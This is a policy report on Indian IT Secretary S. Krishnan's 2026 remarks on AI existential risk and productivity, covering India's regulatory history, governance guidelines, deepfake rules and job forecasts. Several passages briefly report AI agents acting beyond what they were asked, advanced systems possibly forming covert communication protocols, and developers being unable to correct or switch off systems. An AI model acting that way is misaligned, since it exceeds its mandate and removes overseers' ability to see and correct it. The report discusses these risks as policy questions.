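# S. Krishnan on AI's existential risk and productivity gains, September 2026

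## What Krishnan said in September 2026 and the background to it

In September 2026 S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), said that the existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is real but that India must still harness AI's productivity gains. He added that the government's position on regulating AI was evolving and that it was considering AI governance groups. MeitY leads India's AI policy, and as late as December 2025 Krishnan had argued that existing laws were enough to deal with AI's risks, so his September remarks show how far the ministry had moved in nine months. The remarks also came during an argument abroad, where Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, had just called on developers to slow the pace, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead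 on AI models* (2026) reported on 12 September.

### The wording

*AI’s existential risk is real, but India must harness its productivity gains* (2026), published by the Indian business magazine Business Today on the afternoon of 18 September, is the only account of the remarks found so far. No transcript, video or second news report has turned up. The claim about existential risk and the call to harness productivity come from the headline. The points about regulation and governance groups come from a summary line in which the reporter writes of "our government's position", which is plainly a paraphrase. It would be unwise to rely heavily on single words, because "real" and "must" may be Krishnan's, or an editor may have chosen them to fit a headline.

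According to Business Today's summary, the government is "considering building" AI Governance Groups, but it had already set up an inter-ministerial AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) in April 2026. Krishnan may have meant additional bodies. But the magazine capitalises "AI Governance Groups" as if it were a name, so the phrase seems more likely to be a garbled reference to AIGEG.

The occasion is also uncertain. Krishnan had spoken about chips the day before, and Business Standard's *India key country for future of semiconductor manufacturing* (2026) reported those remarks with a tag for Semicon India 2026, a chip industry trade event. Business Today tagged its AI story with Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on supply chains for chips and AI. He may therefore have made the AI remark in a similar setting, but nothing firmer ties it to Semicon India.

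Krishnan's quoted words on other occasions offer some check on the paraphrase. He has long talked about productivity. In NDTV's *India's IT Secretary Says Humans Must Always Remain In The Loop*, he argues that higher productivity from AI could help India become a developed nation within two decades. IANS's *AI can boost productivity, governance, financial inclusion in India* (2026) relayed a May 2026 ministry statement, according to which he made much the same case for health care, education and manufacturing.

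"Evolving" also seems a fair description, though perhaps an understated one. In December 2025 he told an industry conference that "innovation is the primary objective" and warned against excessive regulation, according to KNN India's *Existing Laws Adequate For AI Risks, Excessive Regulation May Hurt Innovation* (2025). By July 2026 he was saying that the time had probably come "to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reported that later that month he called for "a well-calibrated set of rules" and pointed out that even the United States, once the most vocal opponent of regulation, now controlled access to some advanced models.

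The existential risk claim is the most striking part of the September statement, but it has the least support in Krishnan's own words. Reports of his earlier speeches mention the more immediate dangers of lost jobs, fake videos and cyberattacks. In the NDTV report, he insists on keeping "a human in the loop", meaning a person who oversees what the machine does. His reasons there are to avoid accidental mistakes and make the worker more capable, not to prevent human extinction.

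### What a secretary can decide

A secretary is the highest civil servant in an Indian ministry. He advises and answers to the minister but does not sit in the cabinet. Krishnan belongs to the Indian Administrative Service, the career corps that fills most senior posts in India's central and state governments. NDTV identifies him as a Tamil Nadu cadre officer, which means the service assigned him to that southern state.

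Krishnan's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, holds the portfolios for railways, electronics and information technology, and information and broadcasting (The Week, *We are moving from a consumer nation to a product nation*, 2026). That workload may be one reason why Krishnan does so much of the public explaining of AI policy, at home and abroad. For example, he was the guest when the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, previewed the international AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 (CSIS, *Previewing India's AI Impact Summit with MeitY Secretary S. Krishnan*, transcript, 2025).

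Krishnan has described the limits of his office. In July 2026, reporters asked him when an AI law would appear. According to The Pioneer, he replied that officials can "prepare draft legislation", but that he could not comment on when it would come out. The cabinet has to approve a government bill and Parliament has to pass it. Ministries have more freedom with rules under an existing Act, since Parliament has already delegated the power to make them. The government used that route in February 2026, when it amended the rules under the Information Technology Act to cover AI-generated content. Even when a ministry makes rules, its secretary works under the minister's authority.

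So Krishnan's September remarks did not commit the government to anything, but they still deserve attention because his statements on regulation have stayed close to the minister's. In June, Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India, a news agency, that a new legal framework might be necessary. Krishnan took up the point in July, adding that he and "my Minister" had both said before that they would look at regulation when the time was right. On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), but the paper was still delayed in early December. This suggests that Krishnan's remarks indicate the direction of policy fairly well but not its timing, which is roughly what he told the reporters.

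If Business Today's headline is accurate, Krishnan seems to have gone further in public than his minister on existential risk. Vaishnaw also spoke about AI safety that week, on 17 September, and Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026) quotes him at some length. He said regulation is "primarily about user safety". He thought AI was a harder case than nuclear technology, because people can more easily imagine how to make a physical thing safe. That is a serious view of the problem, but "user safety" is a consumer-protection term, and the quoted remarks contain nothing about threats to humanity as a whole. One headline is not enough to show that the ministry had adopted Krishnan's claim.

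### Existential risk, frontier models and productivity

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A war that killed hundreds of millions of people would fall outside this definition if the survivors could rebuild, because the loss would not be permanent. The usual worry about AI is that developers will build systems more capable than people, fail to give them the intended aims, and then be unable to correct them or switch them off. Some people worry more about misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a pathogen.

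Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a hundred and someone who puts it at one in two could both call the risk "real", but they would probably want quite different policies. Business Today's headline and summary give no probability, date or account of how the harm would come about, so the cautious reading is that Krishnan thinks the possibility should be taken seriously.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and may be unremarkable two years later. Fears of existential risk are mostly about these models. India is unusual in that it is a very large user of technology but does not build frontier models. According to Business Standard, unnamed IT ministry officials told reporters on 21 September, three days after the Krishnan story, "We are not at the frontier end of it." They added that India had always intended to build applications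 and models that work for its own people.

An application is a product that uses a model, such as a service that answers farmers' questions in Marathi. In the ministry's view, the danger comes mainly from what foreign companies train, while the gains come from what Indians do with AI. In practice the two overlap, because an Indian application may well run on a foreign frontier model. India then imports the model's faults as well as its abilities, and needs the owner's permission to keep using it. Krishnan has worried about that dependence. He dislikes the fashionable phrase "sovereign AI" and prefers "strategic autonomy", which he explained in the NDTV report as drawing on many suppliers without becoming dependent on any one of them.

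Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per worker or per hour worked. If 100 clerks in a benefits office each handle 20 claims a day, and an AI tool lets each handle 25, productivity rises by 25%. The office could use that same gain to handle 2,500 claims a day instead of 2,000, or to handle 2,000 with 80 clerks instead of 100.

Krishnan tends to assume that productivity gains will lead to something like larger output. In the NDTV report, he argues that governments are always short of people and money, and that AI would let them deliver services "significantly better" within those limits. This is a reasonable hope for a state with long queues and too few staff, but a private employer with a fixed number of customers may use the gains to employ fewer people instead.

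### Jobs, deepfakes and cyberattacks

This is why Krishnan so often discusses unemployment alongside productivity. At a December 2025 conference organised by the business federation FICCI, he warned that AI puts white-collar workers at the highest risk of replacement because it competes with cognitive labour, whereas earlier machines competed with physical labour. In the same speech he praised its power to raise productivity in developing economies, according to Outlook Business' *AI poses highest risk to white-collar jobs, focus must be on upskilling*. About a week later, Careers360's *AI poses lower risk to white-collar jobs in India than West* (2025) carried the more reassuring message that India is less exposed than Western economies, since white-collar work makes up a smaller share of its employment. The two claims are compatible, because an accountant in Pune may be as easy to replace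 as one in Manchester even though such workers are a smaller part of the Indian workforce.

Large-scale job loss would be a social crisis, but neither it nor the other harms that Indian officials regularly raise alongside it would be existential. Much of the Indian debate is about deepfakes, which are fabricated videos, recordings or images that pass for genuine and that people use for fraud, harassment and political deception. When Vaishnaw promised the consultation paper in October, IANS listed ensuring AI safety and curbing the danger from deepfakes together as the paper's key focus.

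In July 2026 Krishnan described cyberattacks by target: crime that costs individuals money and reputation, ransomware that locks up an organisation's data until it pays, and cyber warfare that can undermine governments and national infrastructure. He said AI helps both attackers and defenders. His main conclusion, in The Pioneer's *Build AI, cybersecurity to tackle rising threats* (2026), was that India had "no other option" but to build its own AI capacity. An attack on a power grid could kill people, but the grid would be restored.

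The categories overlap in some of the incidents that alarm AI safety researchers, in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, do things nobody asked them to do. People worried about existential risk see these incidents as small early signs that developers cannot fully control what they build. When reporters raised them on 21 September, ministry officials answered that these were cyber incidents, that reporting them was already mandatory, and that the ministry was tightening the requirements for the timing and content of reports (Business Standard). This answer is sensible as far as it goes, but it treats a question about where the technology is going as a matter of reporting incidents after they happen.

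The distinction matters in practice because governments handle ordinary harms by learning from them. A platform can take down a deepfake, a bank can refund a customer, a ministry can pay to retrain workers, and each case helps officials write a better rule for the next one. India's habit of stretching existing law to cover new AI problems depended on this kind of learning. Governments can't handle an existential catastrophe this way, because there may be none left to learn from the first one. They have to take precautions beforehand, on evidence that will always be incomplete, and most of the systems in question belong to companies outside India.

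None of this makes the September statement contradictory. A government can believe that frontier AI might one day end in disaster and still want its clinics and tax offices to use the tools available now. Many analysts would go further and say that India's priorities are rightly different from those of countries at the frontier. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), they describe wider adoption, and managing its consequences, as the more immediate concern. But a government that believes in a risk ought to act on it. If officials think the existential risk is real, they should have some measure aimed specifically at it, and a deepfake rule would not count. If they think the productivity gains are worth having despite the risk, there should be some evidence that the gains are arriving. The remaining question is what India's government has done about the risk and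 the gains.

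## 2023 to February 2026: relying on existing law and voluntary guidelines

For most of this period, the government held that India did not need a new law to address the risk. On 5 April 2023, in a written reply to Shyam Singh Yadav, a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, Vaishnaw said the government had no plans to legislate on AI or regulate its growth, as Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reported. He accepted that AI carried risks, according to Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*, but pointed to official work on standards and to a series of papers on responsible AI from NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

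A few days earlier, Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the Indian software company Zoho, had asked the government to regulate AI immediately. In an open letter, he and his co-signatories, including Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT, warned of "potentially catastrophic" consequences for humanity and called this an "existential question" for all nations, according to Telematics Wire's *India*. The warning did not persuade the government to legislate, as Vaishnaw's reply to Parliament shows.

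Two months later, MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI after all, through a proposed Digital India Act, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023). The ministry meant this Act to replace the Information Technology Act of 2000 (IT Act), India's main law on digital services. Mohanty and Sahu's *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the ministry's blueprint for the Act mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". By March 2024, the ministry had still not published a draft.

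### The permission rule of March 2024

MeitY then went much further than the blueprint, without a law. A journalist had asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the answer outraged the government. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said Google had broken Indian law. On 1 March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024), platforms also had to warn users that the output might be wrong, embed metadata so that officials could trace AI-generated content, and make sure their systems did not threaten the coming election. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

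Taken literally, the permission rule covered almost everything, since no developer can honestly call a language model fully reliable. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, criticised the ministry for not defining "unreliable" or "platform" and not explaining what would happen to a company that ignored the advisory. Startups warned that the rule could put them out of business while large companies absorbed the cost of compliance. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024), a media law site. Chandrasekhar replied that startups would not need permission, but the text made no exception for them. The legal basis was also doubtful, because the rules under the IT Act did not mention AI models.

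The choice of target also suggests that reliability was not the main worry. Krutrim, a newly launched Indian chatbot, was giving users invented facts, but the Internet Governance Project noted that it attracted far less attention than Gemini.

On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory. It dropped the permission rule and the status report but still wanted immediate compliance with the rest, according to Inc42's *IT Ministry Removes Approval Need For New AI Models Rollout* (2024). Nachiappan saw the reversal as evidence of a nimble government, which seems generous given that the rule lasted two weeks. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed 17 officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, described disagreement within the government. One official suggested that another agency had been behind the advisory, while a second official thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks.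 Anonymous remarks are weak evidence, but such a split would explain why a ministry that said it favoured a "light touch" issued something close to a licensing rule.

### Krishnan on the "existential crisis"

By the end of 2024 the government had stopped ruling out an AI law. On 11 December Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that the government was "open to the idea" but that a new law would need a "lot of consensus", according to The Pioneer's *Modi Govt believes in democratising technology* (2024).

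Krishnan spoke the next day, 12 December 2024, at the Global Economic Policy Forum of the Confederation of Indian Industry, a business federation. He said the government had broadly dealt with the key regulatory questions, apart from a couple of issues such as copyright and the "existential crisis", according to *Work on to assess safety of AI*, a Press Trust of India story in Deccan Herald. But he also said, according to the same story, that AI did not need regulation on account of an existential crisis, and that on copyright India would follow the courts. He seems to have considered the matter open and been content to leave it that way.

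The agency paraphrased both remarks, so "crisis" may not be his word. They still show that he had raised the subject in public nearly two years before his September 2026 statement and had seen no reason to act on it.

He told the forum that developers should instead innovate first, and that the government would then check whether the result was "safe and trusted". Starting with regulation, he said, "would actually hurt innovation".

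### The guidelines of November 2025

The fullest statement of this approach is MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which are not binding. The ministry released them on 5 November, according to the law firm AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). An earlier draft had drawn more than 2,500 public submissions, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a committee to turn them into a final text. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, chaired the committee. Its members included Sharma, who had signed the 2023 letter, and Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the 2024 study of Indian regulation. Krishnan wrote the foreword to the guidelines.

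The committee borrowed its seven principles, or "sutras", from a report on AI in finance for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank. They are:

- trust as the foundation
- people first, which means that humans should keep final control as far as possible
- innovation over restraint
- fairness and equity
- accountability
- systems that users and regulators can understand
- safety, resilience and sustainability

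Most of these would fit any country's AI policy, but innovation over restraint is distinctive. The committee wrote that "all other things being equal, responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint". This is weaker than the slogan, because other things are not equal when a product is plainly dangerous. It works as a tie-breaker and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. That burden is easy to meet for a well-documented harm such as fraud, but very hard to meet for a harm that has never happened.

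The committee sorted AI's risks into six kinds. Malicious use includes deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of training data. Bias and discrimination might lose someone a job. Transparency failures include training a model on personal data without consent. Systemic risks come from market concentration or geopolitical instability. The fifth kind is loss of control over AI systems, which could "disrupt public order and safety". The sixth is national security, which covers autonomous weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure.

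The list does not include human extinction. A year earlier, Mohanty and Sahu had published a list of 13 AI risks, ending with existential risk from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. Mohanty and Sharma were both on the committee, so it almost certainly knew of the argument when it left extinction out.

The committee came closest to addressing existential risk when it discussed loss of control. It accepted that AI systems can change in ways that are hard to predict, and that advanced systems might develop "covert protocols" for communicating with one another. Its main remedy was to place a human at critical decision points who could override an output before it did harm. For systems that work too fast for that, such as automated share trading, the committee suggested circuit breakers that halt the system when it goes outside set limits. It also suggested regular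 testing, audit trails and reporting for critical sectors.

These are sensible precautions for a hospital or an electricity company. They would do much less about a model whose developer has failed to give it the intended aims, because an Indian company that rents the model sees what it produces but not how the developer trained it. This limitation follows from the committee's general approach of governing applications of AI rather than the underlying technology.

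### Why the committee preferred existing law

The committee thought that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime already covered many of the harms. For the rest, it preferred voluntary measures such as industry codes, technical standards and audits. Companies can revise a code faster than Parliament can amend an Act, and regulators can learn from experience with a code which parts should become law. To encourage companies to take part, the committee proposed official certification, technical help and access to "sandboxes", in which they can test products with some legal protection.

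The committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. It said regulators should prioritise "real and present harm" and avoid compulsory approvals and licences unless they judged them necessary. The last point was probably a response to the government's March 2024 advisory, which had told companies to seek permission before releasing some AI models.

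Some of the people Mohanty and Sahu interviewed in 2024 distrusted this reasoning. One scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that helps established companies. Academics told them that existing laws were inadequate for some of the new risks, and they wanted regulators to step in where AI could cause irreversible harm. But most civil society interviewees agreed with industry that India should not pass a comprehensive AI law yet. The remaining disagreement was over how much voluntary promises could achieve in the meantime.

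The committee did not treat existing law as permanently sufficient, and it called for an urgent review of the gaps. It gave the example of AI that reads medical scans, which clinics could misuse to identify female foetuses for illegal abortion. It also wanted some laws loosened, including through a copyright exception that would let developers train models on protected works. Its action plan put amendments in the medium term and new laws for "emerging risks" in the long term. The committee also proposed an inter-ministerial group to coordinate this work.

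### How existing law handles a deepfake scam

A deepfake scam illustrates both the committee's point and the limits of the law. Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which a famous banker seems to recommend a trading app, and posts it on a social network. A retired teacher in Nagpur believes it and loses her savings.

The fraudster is liable under Section 66D of the IT Act, which makes it a crime to cheat by impersonating someone with a computer. The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code, also punishes cheating by impersonation, and its sections on forgery and defamation may apply. The social network is an intermediary, a company that carries other people's content. Section 79 of the IT Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, but only if they meet certain obligations, which include taking down unlawful material.

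It is harder to say whether the company whose AI tool made the video would be liable. Section 79 protects only those who do not start a transmission, choose its recipient or modify its contents, and MeitY's committee thought that many systems that generate content would therefore fall outside it. Even if the company had no immunity, the teacher would still have to show that it had broken some duty to her, and the IT Act of 2000 has no category for the developer of an AI model. A lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin".

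The committee proposed amending the Act and introducing graded liability, which would base a company's responsibility on its function, the level of risk and the care it had taken. Until that happens, the teacher's best hope is that the police catch the fraudster, who may well be anonymous or abroad. The committee conceded that existing laws work only if the authorities enforce them promptly, and it recommended more training for police and prosecutors on AI-enabled crime.

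### Krishnan's line in December 2025

Krishnan presented the guidelines more confidently than this. On 8 December he told CSIS that under the IT Act and its rules "we can deal fairly effectively with misrepresentation", including deepfakes. He did not want to "rush headlong" into tight regulation, and said the report's practical advice was to make better use of existing tools and not add new ones "unless it's absolutely essential".

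Eight days later he told a meeting of Assocham, another business federation, that new AI laws would come only if "absolutely necessary", according to Storyboard18's *India unlikely to rush new AI regulations* (2025). The quoted phrase is a paraphrase, but there is little reason to doubt it because it closely matches what he said at CSIS. He added that the government would not stand by if AI caused harm.

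His case for voluntary compliance rested partly on social media. He told CSIS that platforms had complied voluntarily with a good deal, and that this was "a record we can build on". But at an annual meeting of the India Internet Governance Forum, he cautioned that India had failed to regulate social media and should not repeat that failure with AI, according to Outlook Business' *Current Mechanism For Internet Governance Appears Inadequate*. These views are hard to reconcile, because if social media regulation failed, the platforms' record is a poor argument for trusting AI companies to regulate themselves.

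### The February 2026 amendments on synthetic content

In February 2026 the government wrote binding rules for the harm that Krishnan had said existing law covered. It amended the IT Rules, which set out platforms' duties under the IT Act, to deal with synthetic content, meaning images, audio and video generated or altered with software. Platforms now have three hours to take down unlawful synthetic content. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists "expedited takedown timelines" among the tools for holding companies to account.

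In the Nagpur case, a three-hour limit would reduce the number of later victims, although the teacher's money would probably be gone by then. But three hours gives a moderator little time to judge whether a video is a fraud, a parody or a genuine recording, and a platform that fears losing its legal protection will tend to remove doubtful cases. The duty falls on whoever carries the video, so it does not settle whether the toolmaker is liable.

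Officials had been preparing for mandatory rules. Krishnan said that citizens "have a right to know" when content is AI-generated and that the government would step in if voluntary measures fell short, according to Storyboard18's *Curated content is being used without pay*. Vaishnaw spoke of mandatory watermarks and talks with ministers from more than 30 countries, according to Asianet Newsable's *India seeks global solution to tackle AI's dark side*.

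The committee had called deepfakes a "growing menace" that required immediate action, but it wanted the proposed inter-ministerial group to review the rules and advise MeitY. The ministry amended the rules two months before that group existed. I suspect it acted early because deepfakes have identifiable victims who complain. No such constituency was pressing for rules on loss of control.

### The India AI Impact Summit

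In February 2026, India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, the first held in a developing country. Britain hosted the original AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea and France hosted the next two. India named its meeting the AI Impact Summit and chose people, planet and progress as the theme.

The change of name was deliberate. Krishnan told CSIS two months beforehand that "we have tried to move away from the emphasis on safety and other issues" and towards what AI could do for human development. He connected this with Modi's repeated advice to officials not to look at AI with fear. He thought poorer countries could use AI to "leapfrog" stages of development, for instance by giving scarce doctors better diagnostic tools.

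Critics, especially in the Western press, said that India had set aside safety and the dangers of frontier models. Ravindran, who had chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, answered them in an interview with Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India, published as Singh and Ravindran (2026), *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*. He was defending his own work, and Singh had opened the interview by calling the criticism wrong.

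He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. Because that figure includes access, one of the topics that the critics said had displaced safety, it does not show that they were wrong. The summit's results are better evidence. Twenty-two countries endorsed his group's guidance note on AI governance, and the group planned a Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tests and good practice for countries with few resources. But the note only lists issues that a national policy should address, and Ravindran said that almost none of its supporters would have accepted anything prescriptive. The library did not get enough money to develop its own tests.

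AI companies also signed commitments at the summit to consider the needs of developing countries and to publish figures on how people use their models, although two companies declined to sign. Ravindran argued, fairly, that governments cannot make policy on jobs without such figures, but the figures would be little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

Ravindran's better argument was about priorities. Where people may come to rely on AI for basic health care and schooling, he said, it makes no sense to begin by announcing "a 0.0001 percent existential risk". The argument depends heavily on that number. It means one chance in a million, or 8,000 expected deaths among eight billion people, and at that risk a government could reasonably put clinics first. If the chance were one in a hundred, there would be 80 million expected deaths. Ravindran gave no source for his figure and was probably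 speaking loosely. When Singh asked him for the most overused term in AI safety, he named both "existential risk" and "explainability", which may help explain why his committee left extinction off its list.

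## January to May 2026: the productivity gains India expects and the evidence for them

Ravindran's case for putting clinics and schools ahead of remote dangers depends on AI helping clinics and schools a good deal. In the first half of 2026, Krishnan and other officials went further and predicted that AI would raise output across the economy and create more jobs than it destroyed. Almost all their large numbers were projections. The measured gains are smaller, and the best evidence for them comes from outside India.

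### The government's argument

Officials broadly argue that AI lets each worker produce more, and that India has more to gain than rich countries because its workers produce so little now. They think AI threatens a smaller share of India's jobs because few Indians do white-collar work. They also expect that fitting AI to farms, factories and hospitals will take a lot of work, which Indian engineers can do at home and abroad.

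Krishnan made most of this case in The Federal's *AI Impact Summit*, an interview from just before the February summit. He said AI could "considerably" enhance human productivity, and that India had to adopt it to become a developed country by 2047. He has also claimed that India has far greater potential than other countries to raise productivity with AI. In the foreword to *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a NITI Aayog report named after the official goal of a developed India, the think tank's chief executive, B.V.R. Subrahmanyam, wrote that to grow at 8% a year, the country had "no option but to significantly raise productivity across the economy".

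The claim about white-collar work looks right, although one official figure is confusing. NITI Aayog's *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* (2025) puts technology services at 13% of the total workforce. But it also counts 7.5 to 8 million technology workers, which would make the whole workforce about 60 million, and it puts some 400 million Indians in the informal sector alone. Technology and customer service together employ around 10 million people, so their share can't be much above 2.5%.

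This works against the claim about large gains. Chatbots and coding assistants mostly help people who read, write and calculate for a living. If few Indians do such work, AI threatens few jobs but also has less work to speed up. An office worker usually produces far more than a farm labourer, which reduces the conflict between the two claims but doesn't remove it.

Krishnan answers that applications will bring AI to people outside offices. In the interview that Careers360 carried in December 2025, he said that small, highly skilled teams build the models, while developing and deploying applications would take "a lot of trained human resources". In June 2026, he told an event for the Software Technology Parks of India, a government body that promotes software exports, that once people deploy applications, "that is where truly the revenue will be", according to Outlook Business.

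The argument depends heavily on deployment. Krishnan acknowledged at a business summit on 9 July that the deployment of AI in enterprises was "still lagging, not just in India but across the world", according to The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India's goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026). He saw an opportunity for the offices in India where multinational companies do their own technology work, but the lag also means that most of the gains had yet to arrive.

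Low productivity does not guarantee a large gain either. A farmer with two acres and no irrigation may get useful advice from an AI service and still produce very little, because he mainly lacks land and water.

### Krishnan on jobs

Krishnan's bluntest warning was still from his FICCI speech of 18 December 2025, where he said AI most threatens "people who work with their minds", according to News Arena's *Upskilling can counter AI risk to white-collar jobs* (2025). He thought companies might be tempted to "look for the early wins and forget about the long-term issues". But he believed new kinds of work would more than make up for the losses if workers retrained.

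By February, Krishnan was putting reassurance about jobs first. He told the summit on 16 February that AI was unlikely to do major harm to employment, according to Deccan Herald's *Policymakers and industry leaders urge employees to focus on reskilling* (2026). He told The Federal, "Net-net, more jobs will be created."

In The Hindu's *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026), he said IT companies had told him that many coding jobs would be difficult to sustain because a bot could do them. The companies expected to need people who understood farming or manufacturing, could choose the right data, and could adapt a system to a particular customer. Many existing employees would have to retrain, and he pointed to Future Skills Prime, a government programme meant to help them.

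This is plausible, but it assumes that AI will remain poor at the work of deploying AI. An agent that can write the code may also learn to pick the data and adjust the settings. Krishnan assumed something like that when he told The Hindu that the practical utility of AI agents was uncertain and that the vision of agents taking over was "still far off". That judgement dated quickly, and by September his ministry was answering questions about misbehaving agents.

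Krishnan never entirely stopped discussing job losses. In a ministry statement of 25 May carried by IANS, he acknowledged concerns about cognitive jobs, and in August he said he did not believe AI would be "entirely labour-replacing", according to NDTV. That assurance is weak, because it would hold even if AI replaced half of all workers.

### The four million jobs

Krishnan's main evidence was a jobs forecast that he attributed to NITI Aayog. He told The Federal that AI might destroy about 2 million jobs and would create 4 million. That would be a net gain of about 2 million jobs for India.

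The two outcomes belong to alternative futures in NITI Aayog's roadmap, which it prepared with the consultancy BCG and the industry association Nasscom. In one, India carries on as usual, and in the other it acts quickly on education and retraining.

| Workforce | 2023 | 2031, business as usual | 2031, with fast action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 7.5–8 million | 6 million | 10 million |
| Customer service | 2–2.5 million | 1.8 million | 3.1 million |

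The two workforces together might shrink by roughly 2 million in the first future or grow by roughly 3 million in the second. These outcomes are alternatives, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense.

Even the 4 million is hard to find in the detailed figures. It comes from a foreword by Debjani Ghosh, a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog, who wrote of "up to 4 million new opportunities". The table's figures give an increase of at most 3.6 million from 2023. The gap between the two technology scenarios for 2031 is 4 million, which may be where the number came from. If so, it compares a good future with a bad one and is a poor measure of how many jobs India would add.

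In the scenarios, an IT company's revenue is its number of workers multiplied by what it earns from each. NITI Aayog expects the industry's revenue to grow by 3–9% a year and the price it charges per worker by 5–8%. The number of workers falls by 4.6% a year if revenue grows by 3% and the price by 8%, and rises by 3.8% a year if revenue grows by 9% and the price by 5%. Rising output per worker therefore threatens jobs unless the industry finds new customers faster than its productivity improves. NITI Aayog hopes they will come from new uses of AI, such as drug discovery, and from multinationals expanding their Indian offices.

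The favourable case also depends on substantial government action. NITI Aayog proposed an India AI Talent Mission to put AI into school and university courses, retrain workers and attract researchers from abroad. It noted that India produced fewer than 500 AI-related PhDs a year and had only half the AI specialists employers wanted.

LinkedIn counted 311,000 AI-related jobs added in India since 2023, according to Business Today's *India added 311,000 AI related jobs since 2023* (2026). LinkedIn's country head said that AI engineering roles had grown by 51% in a year. The 311,000 jobs are less than a tenth of 4 million, with five years to go, and the count does not subtract any jobs that disappeared over the same period.

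In March, Parliament received a bolder forecast from its Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The committee's report, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), drew largely on evidence from MeitY and forecasts that AI will add 4.7 million technology jobs by 2027. That would enlarge the 2023 technology workforce by about 60% in four years, but the report gives no method for the forecast.

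### The forecasts of extra output

NITI Aayog's best-known economic projection, produced with the consultancy McKinsey, is that faster adoption of AI across industries could add $500–600 billion to India's GDP by 2035. The projection starts from GDP of $3.6 trillion in 2024, which would reach $6.6 trillion in 2035 at the current growth rate of 5.7%, or $8.3 trillion at the 8% the government wants. Faster adoption would therefore close about a third of the gap, raising annual growth to around 6.4 or 6.5%.

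A second projection covers research and development, where AI might help companies design drugs or vehicles. Outlook Business reported NITI Aayog's range as $280–475 billion by 2035. Such a wide range seems appropriate because nobody knows how many useful drugs AI will find.

The adoption model covers about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities in 16 sectors. McKinsey's analysts estimated how much of each sector's work AI and robots could take over by 2035, allowing for wages and the cost of the technology. They then treated the displaced workers as extra labour. If machines take over a fifth of the work in a sector with 100 workers, the sector in effect has 120 workers in the model, each producing what a worker produced in 2022. The GDP gain is the output of the additional 20.

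This means the analysts assumed that everyone whose work AI takes over would find other work in the same sector, at the same productivity or at most 20% below it. They also assumed that somebody would buy the additional output. These may be reasonable simplifications for estimating what the economy could produce, but the result isn't evidence that AI won't cause unemployment, because the analysts ruled unemployment out at the start. They also assumed that Indian companies would adopt AI faster than in the past, while conceding that past adoption had been slow.

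The parliamentary committee's figures are worse. Its report puts AI's contribution at $967 billion by 2035, "accounting for 10%" of a $5 trillion GDP target, but $967 billion is 19% of $5 trillion. It also repeats an estimate that AI would add $450–500 billion by 2025. The committee presented the report on 30 March 2026, three months after 2025 ended, but the passage does not examine whether AI had added that amount.

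### The finance ministry's doubts

The finance ministry's economists were much more cautious. In January 2026, their annual Economic Survey included a chapter on AI, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, which gave no GDP forecast of its own. They worried that companies would use AI to replace people in lower-cost service work faster than those workers could find other jobs, but also that holding AI back would trap firms at low productivity. They saw India's problem as "how to pace its diffusion".

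They proposed an AI Economic Council to pace AI adoption. It would assess the effect on employment before major deployments, and it might sort uses of AI into those to deploy now, those to pilot and those to defer. It would also work with companies on a ten-year plan showing which jobs and regions AI was likely to hit. This is much more cautious than NITI Aayog's call for faster adoption or Krishnan's advice to the industry to ride the wave. Chiranjib Sen of BML Munjal University complained in The India Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and India's Industrial Strategy* (2026) that the recommendations in the government's various AI papers were "not closely aligned".

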